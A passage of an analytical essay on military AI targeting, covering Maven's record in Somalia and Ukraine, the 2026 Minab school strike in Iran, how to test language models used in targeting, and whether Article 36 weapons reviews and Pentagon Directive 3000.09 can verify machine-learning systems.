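At Barisha, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a damage assessment would show that the attack hit it. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was to treat the men inside as a threat, and neither measurement would reveal that. The case also complicates the argument that software protects civilians by detecting what people miss. The analysts missed the vehicle, and the men might have driven home safely if Maven had missed it too. Higher recall for vehicles helps civilians only if someone can then find out who is in them.

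### Before and after Maven in Somalia

The same investigation compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven's team first installed its algorithms there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the findings, gives the numbers in the first three rows:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
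| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and the other 19 from a higher number of deaths per strike.

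The rise in the share of harmful strikes is also weak evidence by itself. The published fractions correspond to about nine harmful strikes out of 64 (14%) in the first period and 31 out of 153 (20%) in the second. If the true risk had stayed the same, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20% would require roughly 600 strikes in each period.

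Other changes in 2017 make the comparison harder to interpret. In March President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. According to Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa and is cited in The War Horse, the old standard called for evidence such as informants, video and intercepted communications. The administration also let less senior officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

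These changes could easily have increased the number of strikes and the risk of each one. General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of Africa Command, said the looser rules let the military attack targets faster, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. In the same article, an American with experience of both wars recalled that a strike in Afghanistan normally had to pass five checks and that the requirements in Africa were lower.

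The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven to about one in five, but Airwars' totals don't separate the effect of the looser rules from that of Maven or other factors. If the looser rules alone would have raised the share to one in four, Maven or something else reduced the harm. If they would have raised it only to one in six, something other than the rules added to the harm.

The groups being compared have problems too. The "before" period includes about eight months under the looser rules, which blurs the contrast. Special operators in Somalia at first disconnected Maven's software, so some of the "after" strikes probably didn't use it. The El Burr strike belongs to the later period, but its known failures were human. A military review found that analysts disagreed about who was in the vehicle and felt pressure to strike quickly. The review also found that the strike had followed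 standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023), which supported the reporting on the review.

Even the number of American strikes is uncertain. A UN analysis cited by Horn Diplomat counted 74 airstrikes in Somalia from January 2016 to October 2017, only 14 of them "US supported". Airwars attributes 64 to the United States over an only slightly longer period. The two sources may define a US strike differently, but the earlier total could also include attacks by other forces. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* explains that the CIA doesn't confirm or deny its strikes, and that several forces operate in the country.

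Shabibi acknowledges much of this. In The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, he concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair and narrower than the headline. The study doesn't support the claim that AI protected Somali civilians, but it couldn't have detected a modest benefit. Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but to demonstrate that, the company would need the same strike-by-strike records that its critics lack.

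Airwars could use its existing data to make a better comparison, between strikes from April to November 2017 and those from the following months. This would hold the looser rules roughly constant, but the sample from before Maven arrived would be very small. A stronger test would be to run Maven on archived video from strikes with well-established outcomes, including many that harmed nobody, and record when it flagged civilians and when it raised false alarms. The military holds the video, so only the military or someone it trusts could run that test.

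Newer campaigns won't necessarily provide better data. According to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran. That is more than enough strikes for a statistical study, but too few were carried out without Maven to provide a good comparison.

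### Video of hits in Ukraine

Ukraine comes closer to keeping a systematic record. Its drone units upload video of their hits, and officials outside the unit check the video before crediting the result. Verified hits earn points that the unit can spend on drones and other equipment. The government also lets developers train models on battlefield data, so developers can use footage of a new Russian decoy soon after a drone records it.

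The method works well for tanks, guns and trucks. A second drone can film the attack, and the footage often shows the target before the explosion and the wreck after it. This preserves some of the evidence that a strike normally destroys, so a checker can dispute the crew's identification of the target. The points give crews a reason to film everything that looks like a success, but also to claim wrecks that someone else hit earlier, which is why the outside check matters.

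A high confirmation rate still doesn't measure targeting accuracy. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, uploads video of 40 apparent hits and gets 38 confirmed. Its claims are 95% correct, but the other 60 drones may have lost their signal, missed or hit the wrong thing, and the unit earns nothing by uploading those videos. To score a targeting model, officials would need footage from every attack it proposed and a sample of the proposals crews rejected.

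Video is much weaker evidence about who was inside a building, or whether a man in dark clothes was a soldier. The footage can also distort developers' training data, because it mostly shows vehicles that crews found and hit. A model may score well on it and still miss the vehicles that Russian crews hide best.

The United States could have used Ukrainian observations to measure Maven's accuracy in 2022. Kraus reports that on some days the 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine 70 possible targets found with Maven's help, often with a time stamp, an elevation and an approximate location. Ukrainian drone crews could have checked a random sample of those locations and reported what they found. Even 100 reports would have been enough to estimate Maven's wartime precision to within about ten percentage points, but neither government has published such an estimate.

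## The 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they used the Maven Smart System to help hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first-day figure.

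Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he also said that it identified the best-placed unit for each strike and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions. Maven could therefore contribute to a strike even if none of its object-detection models had processed an image of the target.

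On the first morning, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. About 120 children died.

### The death toll and the unpublished findings

Early death counts were higher than recent ones. In March, an NPR article carried by Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gave at least 168. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. By 8 October, Airwars (2026) had documented at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In late November, O'Connor gave 156, including 120 children. The best current estimate is 156 or 157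 deaths, though these counts may share some sources.

An American official told the Associated Press that the US military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and a formal investigation followed. Investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

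On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It had not done so by 26 November. Airwars notes that, as of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base and had not officially admitted harming civilians. Videos, satellite images and the preliminary finding are good evidence that the United States was responsible, but the explanations of how the mistake happened rely much more on anonymous officials.

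### A description about ten years out of date

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Its building had once been inside the base's perimeter. Livingstone cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International that dates the wall between them, and a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the other changes:

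| Period | Change visible from above |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall separates the school from the base |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | The site gains separate entrances |
| By 2017 | An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth |
| 2022 | More walls separate a medical clinic from the other buildings |

According to CNN's sources, American planners believed the site was part of the naval base. If so, their description of it was about ten years out of date, even if someone had opened or edited the record more recently.

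Unlike the image-recognition errors in Somalia or the Philippines, this error comes from the data stored about the location. A model that labelled the school "building" would be right, and an image test would count the detection as a success. The software would then attach the stored description, "naval base", as in the earlier example of a clinic still listed as a weapons store. Improving the model's recall or precision for buildings would not change the outcome.

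Image analysis could still have helped if someone had used it to check the record. A wall and a play area are visible from above, so software that compares old and new pictures might have flagged the site as changed. Detecting such changes is a different task from detecting buildings, and it needs its own test set of places whose use has changed.

### Warnings and missed checks

Three sources told CNN that officials had received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence on targets in Iran. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says senior officers ignored the warnings and that, according to the sources, this contributed directly to the strike. The Decoder, summarising reporting by Bloomberg and the LA Times, adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also describes flaws in the Defense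 Intelligence Agency's target databases and a delayed move to a newer database.

These two accounts can both be true, because a database can contain a correct note while the field that planners and software read is still set to "naval base". If that is what happened, the military had the right information but no process that required anyone to resolve the contradiction.

The older safeguards might not have done so either. A new photograph with a ten-year-old description would pass the 90-day check on imagery, and the no-strike list protects only schools that someone has entered correctly.

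Public sources would have been enough to raise doubts. A Reuters investigation in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had a website and had been active online for years, and that bright murals covered the wall facing the base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that comparing old and new satellite images could have revealed the change, but that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a review.

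Time pressure is a weak excuse for failing to check a fixed site, because analysts could have done it before the war started. If an analyst takes ten minutes to compare two images, checking 1,000 sites takes 167 hours, or about three working days for seven analysts. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. The short time needed for these checks supports that argument, although planners would also have needed recent, cloud-free images of every site.

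Some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person, according to The Decoder. Human review matters because an enemy could falsely label a barracks as a school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that checks target records is useful only if it draws on newer evidence than the records do. Testers could run it on files for buildings known to have changed use and for buildings that have not, then measure how often it catches the changes and how often it wrongly flags unchanged buildings.

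### Software fault or human error

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a common human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. These officials were admitting a failure by their own side, which makes them more believable, but the Pentagon was promoting AI at the time and had a reason to protect its reputation.

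Later reports gave the software a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. O'Connor summarises press accounts, sourced to US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if so, that person may have relied on Maven's recommendation.

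Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September 2026). This could be true even if Maven recommended the school. Software that reads "naval base" in an official database and puts the site on a list has done what its designers intended, so it would pass verification. Validation is harder to pass, because a system for choosing targets arguably isn't accurate enough for its purpose if it presents a ten-year-old description without a warning. Whether that counts as Palantir's fault depends partly on what the military asked it to build.

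Larry Lewis, who called for calibrating casualty estimates, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". In his experience, civilian deaths often resulted from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof also puts the responsibility on the buyer. She compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan: the 2015 attack on a medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. The comparison is a useful reminder that forces made disastrous identification errors before language models arrived, but it is less helpful on the effect of scale. A staff that strikes 200 targets a day and gets 1% wrong makes two mistakes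 a day. If new software halves the error rate but lets them strike 1,000, they make five.

The role of Anthropic's model, Claude, is even less clear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike ("Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", The Next Web, June 2026). His statement doesn't settle whether Claude was involved, but it means the company could not say whether the case had revealed a fault in its model. Investigators could find out from the prompts and outputs, if Central Command kept them.

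### Scoring a language model

Published accounts differ on what Claude does inside Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The difference may be mostly in wording, since the 18th Airborne Corps used "points of interest" in 2022 for locations it sent to Ukraine, to avoid calling them targets.

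An object detector outputs a box, a label and a score, which testers can compare with ground truth. A language model might instead output three claims: that a compound houses a missile unit, that trucks arrived there last week and that it should be struck before another compound. Testers can check the first two claims if they know the facts. The third depends on what the commander wants to achieve, and two competent officers may disagree, so testers can measure only how often the model's ranking matches officers' rankings.

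Small error rates also add up in a long answer. If a summary makes ten factual claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being correct, it has only about an 82% chance of being free of errors. The answer may also change when a user rephrases the question, so one good result per file is not enough to validate the system.

Testers also have to decide whether they are measuring faithfulness to the source or truth. These invented cases involve a building that is now a school:

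| The file says | The model writes | Faithful to the file? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval base | Naval base | Yes | No |
| Naval base, with a note that it is now a school | Naval base | No, it omits the note | No |
| Naval base, with a note that it is now a school | The record conflicts with a note that it is a school | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, a model can get a perfect faithfulness score and still help put a school on the target list. The second case is dangerous because a reader who sees only the summary has no sign that anything is missing. To test for it, a team could plant contradictory notes in otherwise ordinary files and count how many the model mentions.

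The public test that Kane and Chaudhry cite, HalluLens, is a general benchmark for invented answers. Frontier models gave false information on roughly 27% to 85% of its short factual questions, and made up answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. These figures do not measure Claude's error rate in Iran. The benchmark dates from 2025, newer models may do better, and answering from intelligence files is a different task from answering from memory. The results do show how much reliability varies with the task, which is a good reason to test a model in the exact use intended.

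The Pentagon's manual for testing AI does not yet cover generative models, and the department has cut its independent test staff. On 1 May it raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say the department has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match. They also worry that a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates will encourage users to defer to it. The coordinates may be exact even when the description of the building is wrong, as in Minab.

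### The hearing of 16 September

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was apparently the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses listed there included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The commission also entered into the record the Red Cross's submission on military AI and Abraham's investigation of Lavender.

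The witnesses' distinction between approving a target and authenticating it applies directly to Minab. An officer can approve a strike by checking that the entry is complete, the weapon is suitable and the paperwork is in order. Authenticating the target means finding current evidence that the place matches the entry. Feldstein later told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. He also warned that design flaws can have outsized effects when software does so much of the combining.

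Members of Congress had been asking for records since March. More than 120 Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target, according to Common Dreams and Semafor. The military could answer both questions with a log of targeting proposals.

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Representative Ansari, 2026) proposed a broader requirement, that the defense secretary report to Congress within 60 days on how the military used AI to plan, target, carry out or evaluate strikes in Iran between 28 February and 10 June. The report's value would depend on what Central Command had recorded at the time. Central Command could not trace Maven's part in the al-Qaim strike, which was one of about 85 that night, and the Iran campaign involved about 150 times as many strikes.

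## Whether legal weapons reviews can verify machine learning

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check that new weapons are lawful before using them. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers software that only proposes targets. Reviewing such software is also difficult in practice, because lawyers need reliable evidence of how it performs.

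### Who has to conduct reviews

The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". According to the text in the ICRC's casebook, the state must determine whether the protocol or other international law that binds the state would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". A review can therefore clear a weapon, rule it out or allow it only under certain conditions.

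More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. Others may also conduct them, since states usually keep their reviews secret. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) describes a 2015 forum at which 14 states compared their procedures.

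The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains Article 36. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel said in 2016 that legal reviews were the best way for a state to ensure it used only lawful means of warfare.

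Sources conflict on whether Israel conducts legal reviews of weapons in practice. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* reports that Israel conducts reviews much like those under Article 36. The legal journal JUSTICE says that the United States, "unlike Israel", has adopted review procedures. The disagreement may come from different definitions of a review, and Israel has not published a review that would settle the matter. It isn't publicly known whether Israel reviewed Lavender or the Gospel.

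Some lawyers argue that both countries have a legal duty anyway. The Red Cross bases this duty on the Geneva Conventions themselves, which oblige states to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. Buchan thinks this requires a check before a force fields a weapon, but not the earlier reviews or the coverage of a wider range of law that Article 36 adds. The Lieber Institute's *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* cites human rights law as another basis. Israel is a party to the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the UN committee that interprets it favours legality reviews of new weapons.

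### The steps of a review

Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure. A standing committee can conduct the review, but so can a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser. Suppose an army wants to review software that finds military vehicles in drone video of a desert border. Based on the steps and evidence that Buchan describes, the review might go like this:

1. The programme office describes the system, including the version, the training data and the other systems that receive its output.
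2. It states the intended use. Reviewers judge the normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Here, analysts will use the software's flags to look for military vehicles in daytime video.
3. Testers supply their results. For an artillery shell, these would cover ballistics and wounds. For the detector, they show a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% in the desert.
4. Lawyers look for a treaty that specifically bans or restricts the system and find none. They then apply general rules, such as the ban on attacks that aren't directed at a specific military objective, along with any relevant human rights and environmental law.
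5. They attach conditions. Analysts may use the detector only in open desert by day, and must confirm each flag with a second source.
6. A senior official decides whether to approve the system.

The official may also weigh technical, ethical and strategic advice. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), by Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, argues that a finding of unlawfulness should override any advice in favour of the system. The official may still reject a system that is found lawful.

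The army should repeat the review as the project advances. A brief review is enough while engineers are only studying an idea, but it should be more detailed during development. If the army buys the detector from a company or an ally, it still has to do its own review.

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether it can use the system lawfully, so accuracy matters only indirectly. A detector that wastes analysts' time with false flags might still be lawful, and the law sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. The lawyers have to decide whether the errors in the test results would make it too hard for commanders to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

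### Whether software that advises is covered

The protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". The case for leaving out advisory software is that it does not cause harm directly. American policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 US Army regulation limited weapon systems to "components having a direct injuring or damaging effect on individuals or property". Maven's models don't have that direct effect, because a person has to accept their output and then another system has to fire.

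This side also has some historical support, since lawyers often used to treat "means of warfare" as another term for weapons. A wide definition could also be hard to limit, because weather forecasts, maps and radios all help a force attack, and few lawyers would want to review every map update.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The principle is sound, but it doesn't settle whether to review the software, since states review rifles even though soldiers are responsible for whom they shoot.

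Supporters of a broader reading rely on the word "means". Buchan adopts a definition that covers non-weapon equipment with "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". He excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate, but includes Lavender and the Gospel because they help people identify whom and what to attack, even though people make the final decisions. JUSTICE also thinks tools like the Gospel need to be reviewed as means of warfare.

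Klaudia Klonowska reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Article 36*, a yearbook chapter on decision support. She argues that such systems contribute to the "co-production of hostilities" by people and machines. According to Buchan, she concludes that they at least amount to methods of warfare, meaning established ways of using weapons or equipment. A 2022 post on the ICRC's blog goes further and calls for a review of "technologies of warfare", arguing that this term better suits modern conflict.

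Buchan's reading seems better for systems such as Lavender because it keeps the word "means" from being redundant without extending it to maps and radios. It is harder to apply to a language model that summarises intelligence for many purposes, only one of which is choosing targets. Even if every party to the protocol accepted Buchan's reading, it would not bind the United States or Israel, which operate the best-documented systems.

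Published national practice doesn't settle whether legal weapons reviews must cover targeting decision support. In a 2017 joint paper, the Netherlands and Switzerland said that a review of a missile system has to consider a targeting sensor installed as part of it. Denmark reviews weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems. Under wording like this, a vehicle detector inside a missile is covered, but the same detector might not be if it sends its results to an analyst's screen.

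Australia adopted a defence AI policy in March 2026 that requires Article 36 reviews of AI in weapon systems. The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) calls this a meaningful commitment that few states have made, but adds that the policy gives no detail on how testing will work. The phrase "in weapon systems" also leaves unclear whether stand-alone targeting software needs a review.

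Goussac and Liivoja would avoid much of this argument by starting from what a system does. If it helps choose targets, the law on choosing targets applies, and a state has good reason to check whether its forces can obey that law when using the system. This approach also works for states outside the protocol, but a government can still decline to review a system.

### What Pentagon Directive 3000.09 covers

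The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires realistic developmental and operational tests of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including tests against enemies who adapt. Testers must check that later changes haven't degraded critical safety features. The armed service that owns the system must also monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

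Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must confirm, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that lawyers have reviewed the system. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

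The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that cue possible targets to an operator or prioritise targets the operator has selected, which is what much decision support does. The treatment of the same vehicle detector therefore seems to depend on where it is installed:

| Where the detector runs | Testing rules in the directive | Senior review |
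|---|---|---|
| In stand-alone software that sends flags to analysts | Apparently don't apply | No |
| On an armed drone whose operator selects each target | Apply | No |
| On an armed drone that selects and attacks vehicles by itself | Apply | Yes |

The first row is uncertain because the directive takes its definition of a weapon system from another document, so someone could argue that software linked closely enough to weapons is part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's AI test manual applies to AI-enabled systems more broadly, so stand-alone software is still subject to some testing, but not to this directive's duties on legal review, monitoring and unintended attacks.

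Outsiders can't see how the Pentagon applies the directive to particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which systems had been or would be put through the senior review. In its statement to NOTUS, the department said the directive "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive's wording is looser and includes a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human intervention.

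There was apparently no revision in 2025. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from late July, described the update as pending and urged the department to tighten its definitions. It is unclear whether the department has since issued a new text.

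CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the update should cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, because that software increasingly makes the important decisions. But its proposed definition covers only systems that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It would still exclude software that has to wait for an officer's approval, however quickly the officer gives it.

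### Evidence that belongs to the developer

Reviewers rarely produce their own test data. Goussac and Liivoja note that companies may hold extensive performance data useful to a review, but that contracts and trade secrets can prevent them from sharing it. Buchan quotes an older warning that sellers "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". A small country buying a finished product probably has less power to demand the evidence than the Pentagon does.

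The usual proposal is a joint team of lawyers and engineers, since each group can spot problems that the other would miss. Suppose a company reports that its detector classified 380 of 400 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 95%. The test included 25 ambulances, and all 20 errors were ambulances that the detector labelled as military trucks. An engineer may be satisfied with the average. A lawyer who knows that ambulances have special protection would ask for their results separately and learn that the detector got 80% of them wrong.

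Buchan also notes that developers often can't explain why a neural network gives a particular answer. A good test result may then be "more luck than judgement", as with the radar models that recognised vehicles from the ground around them. A score from representative test cases is still useful without an explanation. An explanation matters most when reviewers have to judge how the system will perform somewhere else.

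Joint teams also need the legal power to obtain evidence. The purchase contract can provide it by requiring the company to hand over its training data, its error counts and every version it delivers. The state can also keep its own test set that the company never sees, as the Pentagon's manual requires. Without such contract terms, the engineers on the team may do little more than explain the company's figures to the lawyers.

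### New places and enemy deception

A legal weapons review normally takes place before anyone knows exactly where the next war will be fought. Conditions can greatly affect accuracy. The Air Force algorithm was right only about 25% of the time after a change of sensor.

Buchan proposes tying a weapon's approval to conditions on its use. He imagines an armed robot vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they used the vehicle only in conditions where it worked well. In Australia, a reviewer can already find a system "generally lawful" subject to listed considerations for its use.

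The conditions have to be specific enough for a unit to follow. "Desert" could include a border town, a refugee camp or an oil refinery. A better condition would state the camera angles, lighting and density of civilian traffic that the testers covered. Software could enforce some of these limits, as in Shaya's check on sensor angles.

No condition can stop the enemy from adapting. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Testers can check only for tricks they already know about. To deal with this, a reviewer could set an expiry date on the approval once fighting starts, and renew it only after testers have scored the detector on recent images from the war.

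Buchan says reviewers who doubt that an AI system is predictable may have to restrict it to defence or to stable surroundings, or keep it under direct human control. Human control restricts an autonomous weapon, but in decision support a person already has to approve each target, so requiring it adds little unless the reviewers also specify what that person must check.

### Retraining after approval

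Reviewers approve a particular version, but developers keep changing the model. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying military AI to buying a service rather than a product, which makes a single legal review hard to schedule. During the war in Ukraine, Maven's developers retrained some models overnight, too quickly for any committee to fully review each one before analysts used it.

States and lawyers describe the need for a new review differently. Buchan quotes the British and Australian policies, and a post on the blog of the ICRC gives the Belgian one:

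| Source | What leads to a new review |
|---|---|
| Britain | Any change in a system's use or capability |
| Belgium | A modification that alters the function of a weapon already in service |
| Australia, for autonomous weapons | Review extends through the whole life of the system |
| Directive 3000.09, for senior review | Algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures that differ substantially from those approved |
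| Buchan | A material change, judged case by case |

Buchan rejects continuous review. He argues that a drone modified to be lighter and burn less fuel does not need a new review, but that defensive network software does if engineers modify it to attack an enemy's networks. These cases are easy because the changes are obvious. Retraining, however, can change which vehicles a detector misses without changing its purpose, screen or name, so someone has to test the new version to find out whether the change is material.

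A numerical trigger would make this manageable. Testers would run every new version on a fixed set of cases and request a new legal review only if the score crossed a limit set in the original review. Suppose the desert detector's approval lapses if its measured recall on 100 military vehicles falls below 85%. By chance, a version whose true recall is still 90% would fail about 4% of the time, and one whose true recall has fallen to 80% would pass about 13% of the time.

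With monthly retraining, those odds give a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the detector never gets worse. Using more test vehicles would reduce both kinds of error. The army would also have to replace some of the images from time to time.

Someone also has to act on the triggers. Under Directive 3000.09, much of the testing after fielding is done "as directed by the DOT&E", the test office that lost about half its staff in 2025. The directive is a policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board could apparently also waive its testing rules.

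### How people use the output

A review of the software alone can miss the main risk. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review, and that the problem lies less in their design than in how a force uses them, because they produce so many targets so quickly. If that is right, extending legal reviews to such systems would not by itself have changed much in Gaza.

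Whether a legal review can verify a machine learning system depends on what reviewers treat as its expected use. If the instructions call for an independent examination of each name but analysts normally spend 20 seconds on it, as one source said of Lavender, reviewers should assess the short check. They could dismiss it as misuse only if it were rare. In peacetime, though, they may have only the instructions to rely on.

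Buchan applies his approach to Where's Daddy?, the Israeli tool that alerts operators when a marked person enters his home. Because the tool directs attacks towards homes, he thinks reviewers must warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful damage estimate before each strike. He thinks they should also tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller weapon. These conditions concern the attack rather than the software's accuracy, so they would apply even if the tool located every marked person correctly.

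*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. This is a useful way to organise conditions because a different mistake can occur at each stage. An army might define "Hamas operative" too broadly, put a clerk in the wrong category, or follow a phone that the target has given away. A rule that someone must "verify the target" doesn't specify which of these mistakes the analyst has to look for.

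Conditions on human behaviour are hard to enforce, but an army could monitor compliance by logging review times and rejection rates. The original legal review could set limits for both and require commanders to suspend the tool if a unit falls outside them. A serious military objection is that a suspension during an enemy offensive could lead to deaths. Under a less drastic rule, the unit would keep working while a second team checked a sample of its recent approvals.

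Outsiders would still have little way of knowing whether an army followed such rules. Goussac and Liivoja argue that states can be open about how they conduct reviews even if they keep the results secret. Some are trying, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records a meeting in Geneva where government experts presented their national practices. Sharing methods may help a state without a review procedure set one up, but it doesn't show whether a particular detector passed.

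### A detector moved from the desert to a city

Suppose the army that approved the desert detector now has to fight in a city. Its developers retrain the model on urban images, and the new version scores as well there as the old one did in the desert, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The number of enemy vehicles is the same, but there are far more civilian ones:

| | Old version in the desert | New version in the city |
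|---|---|---|
| Vehicles examined in a day | 500 | 20,000 |
| Military vehicles among them | 100 | 100 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 4 | 199 |
| Precision | 96% | 31% |
| Time per flag for one analyst in an eight-hour shift | 5 minutes | 100 seconds |

A trigger based only on recall and the false positive rate would not go off, because neither has changed. Yet more than two-thirds of the flags are now wrong, and the analyst has a third as much time as before to check each one.

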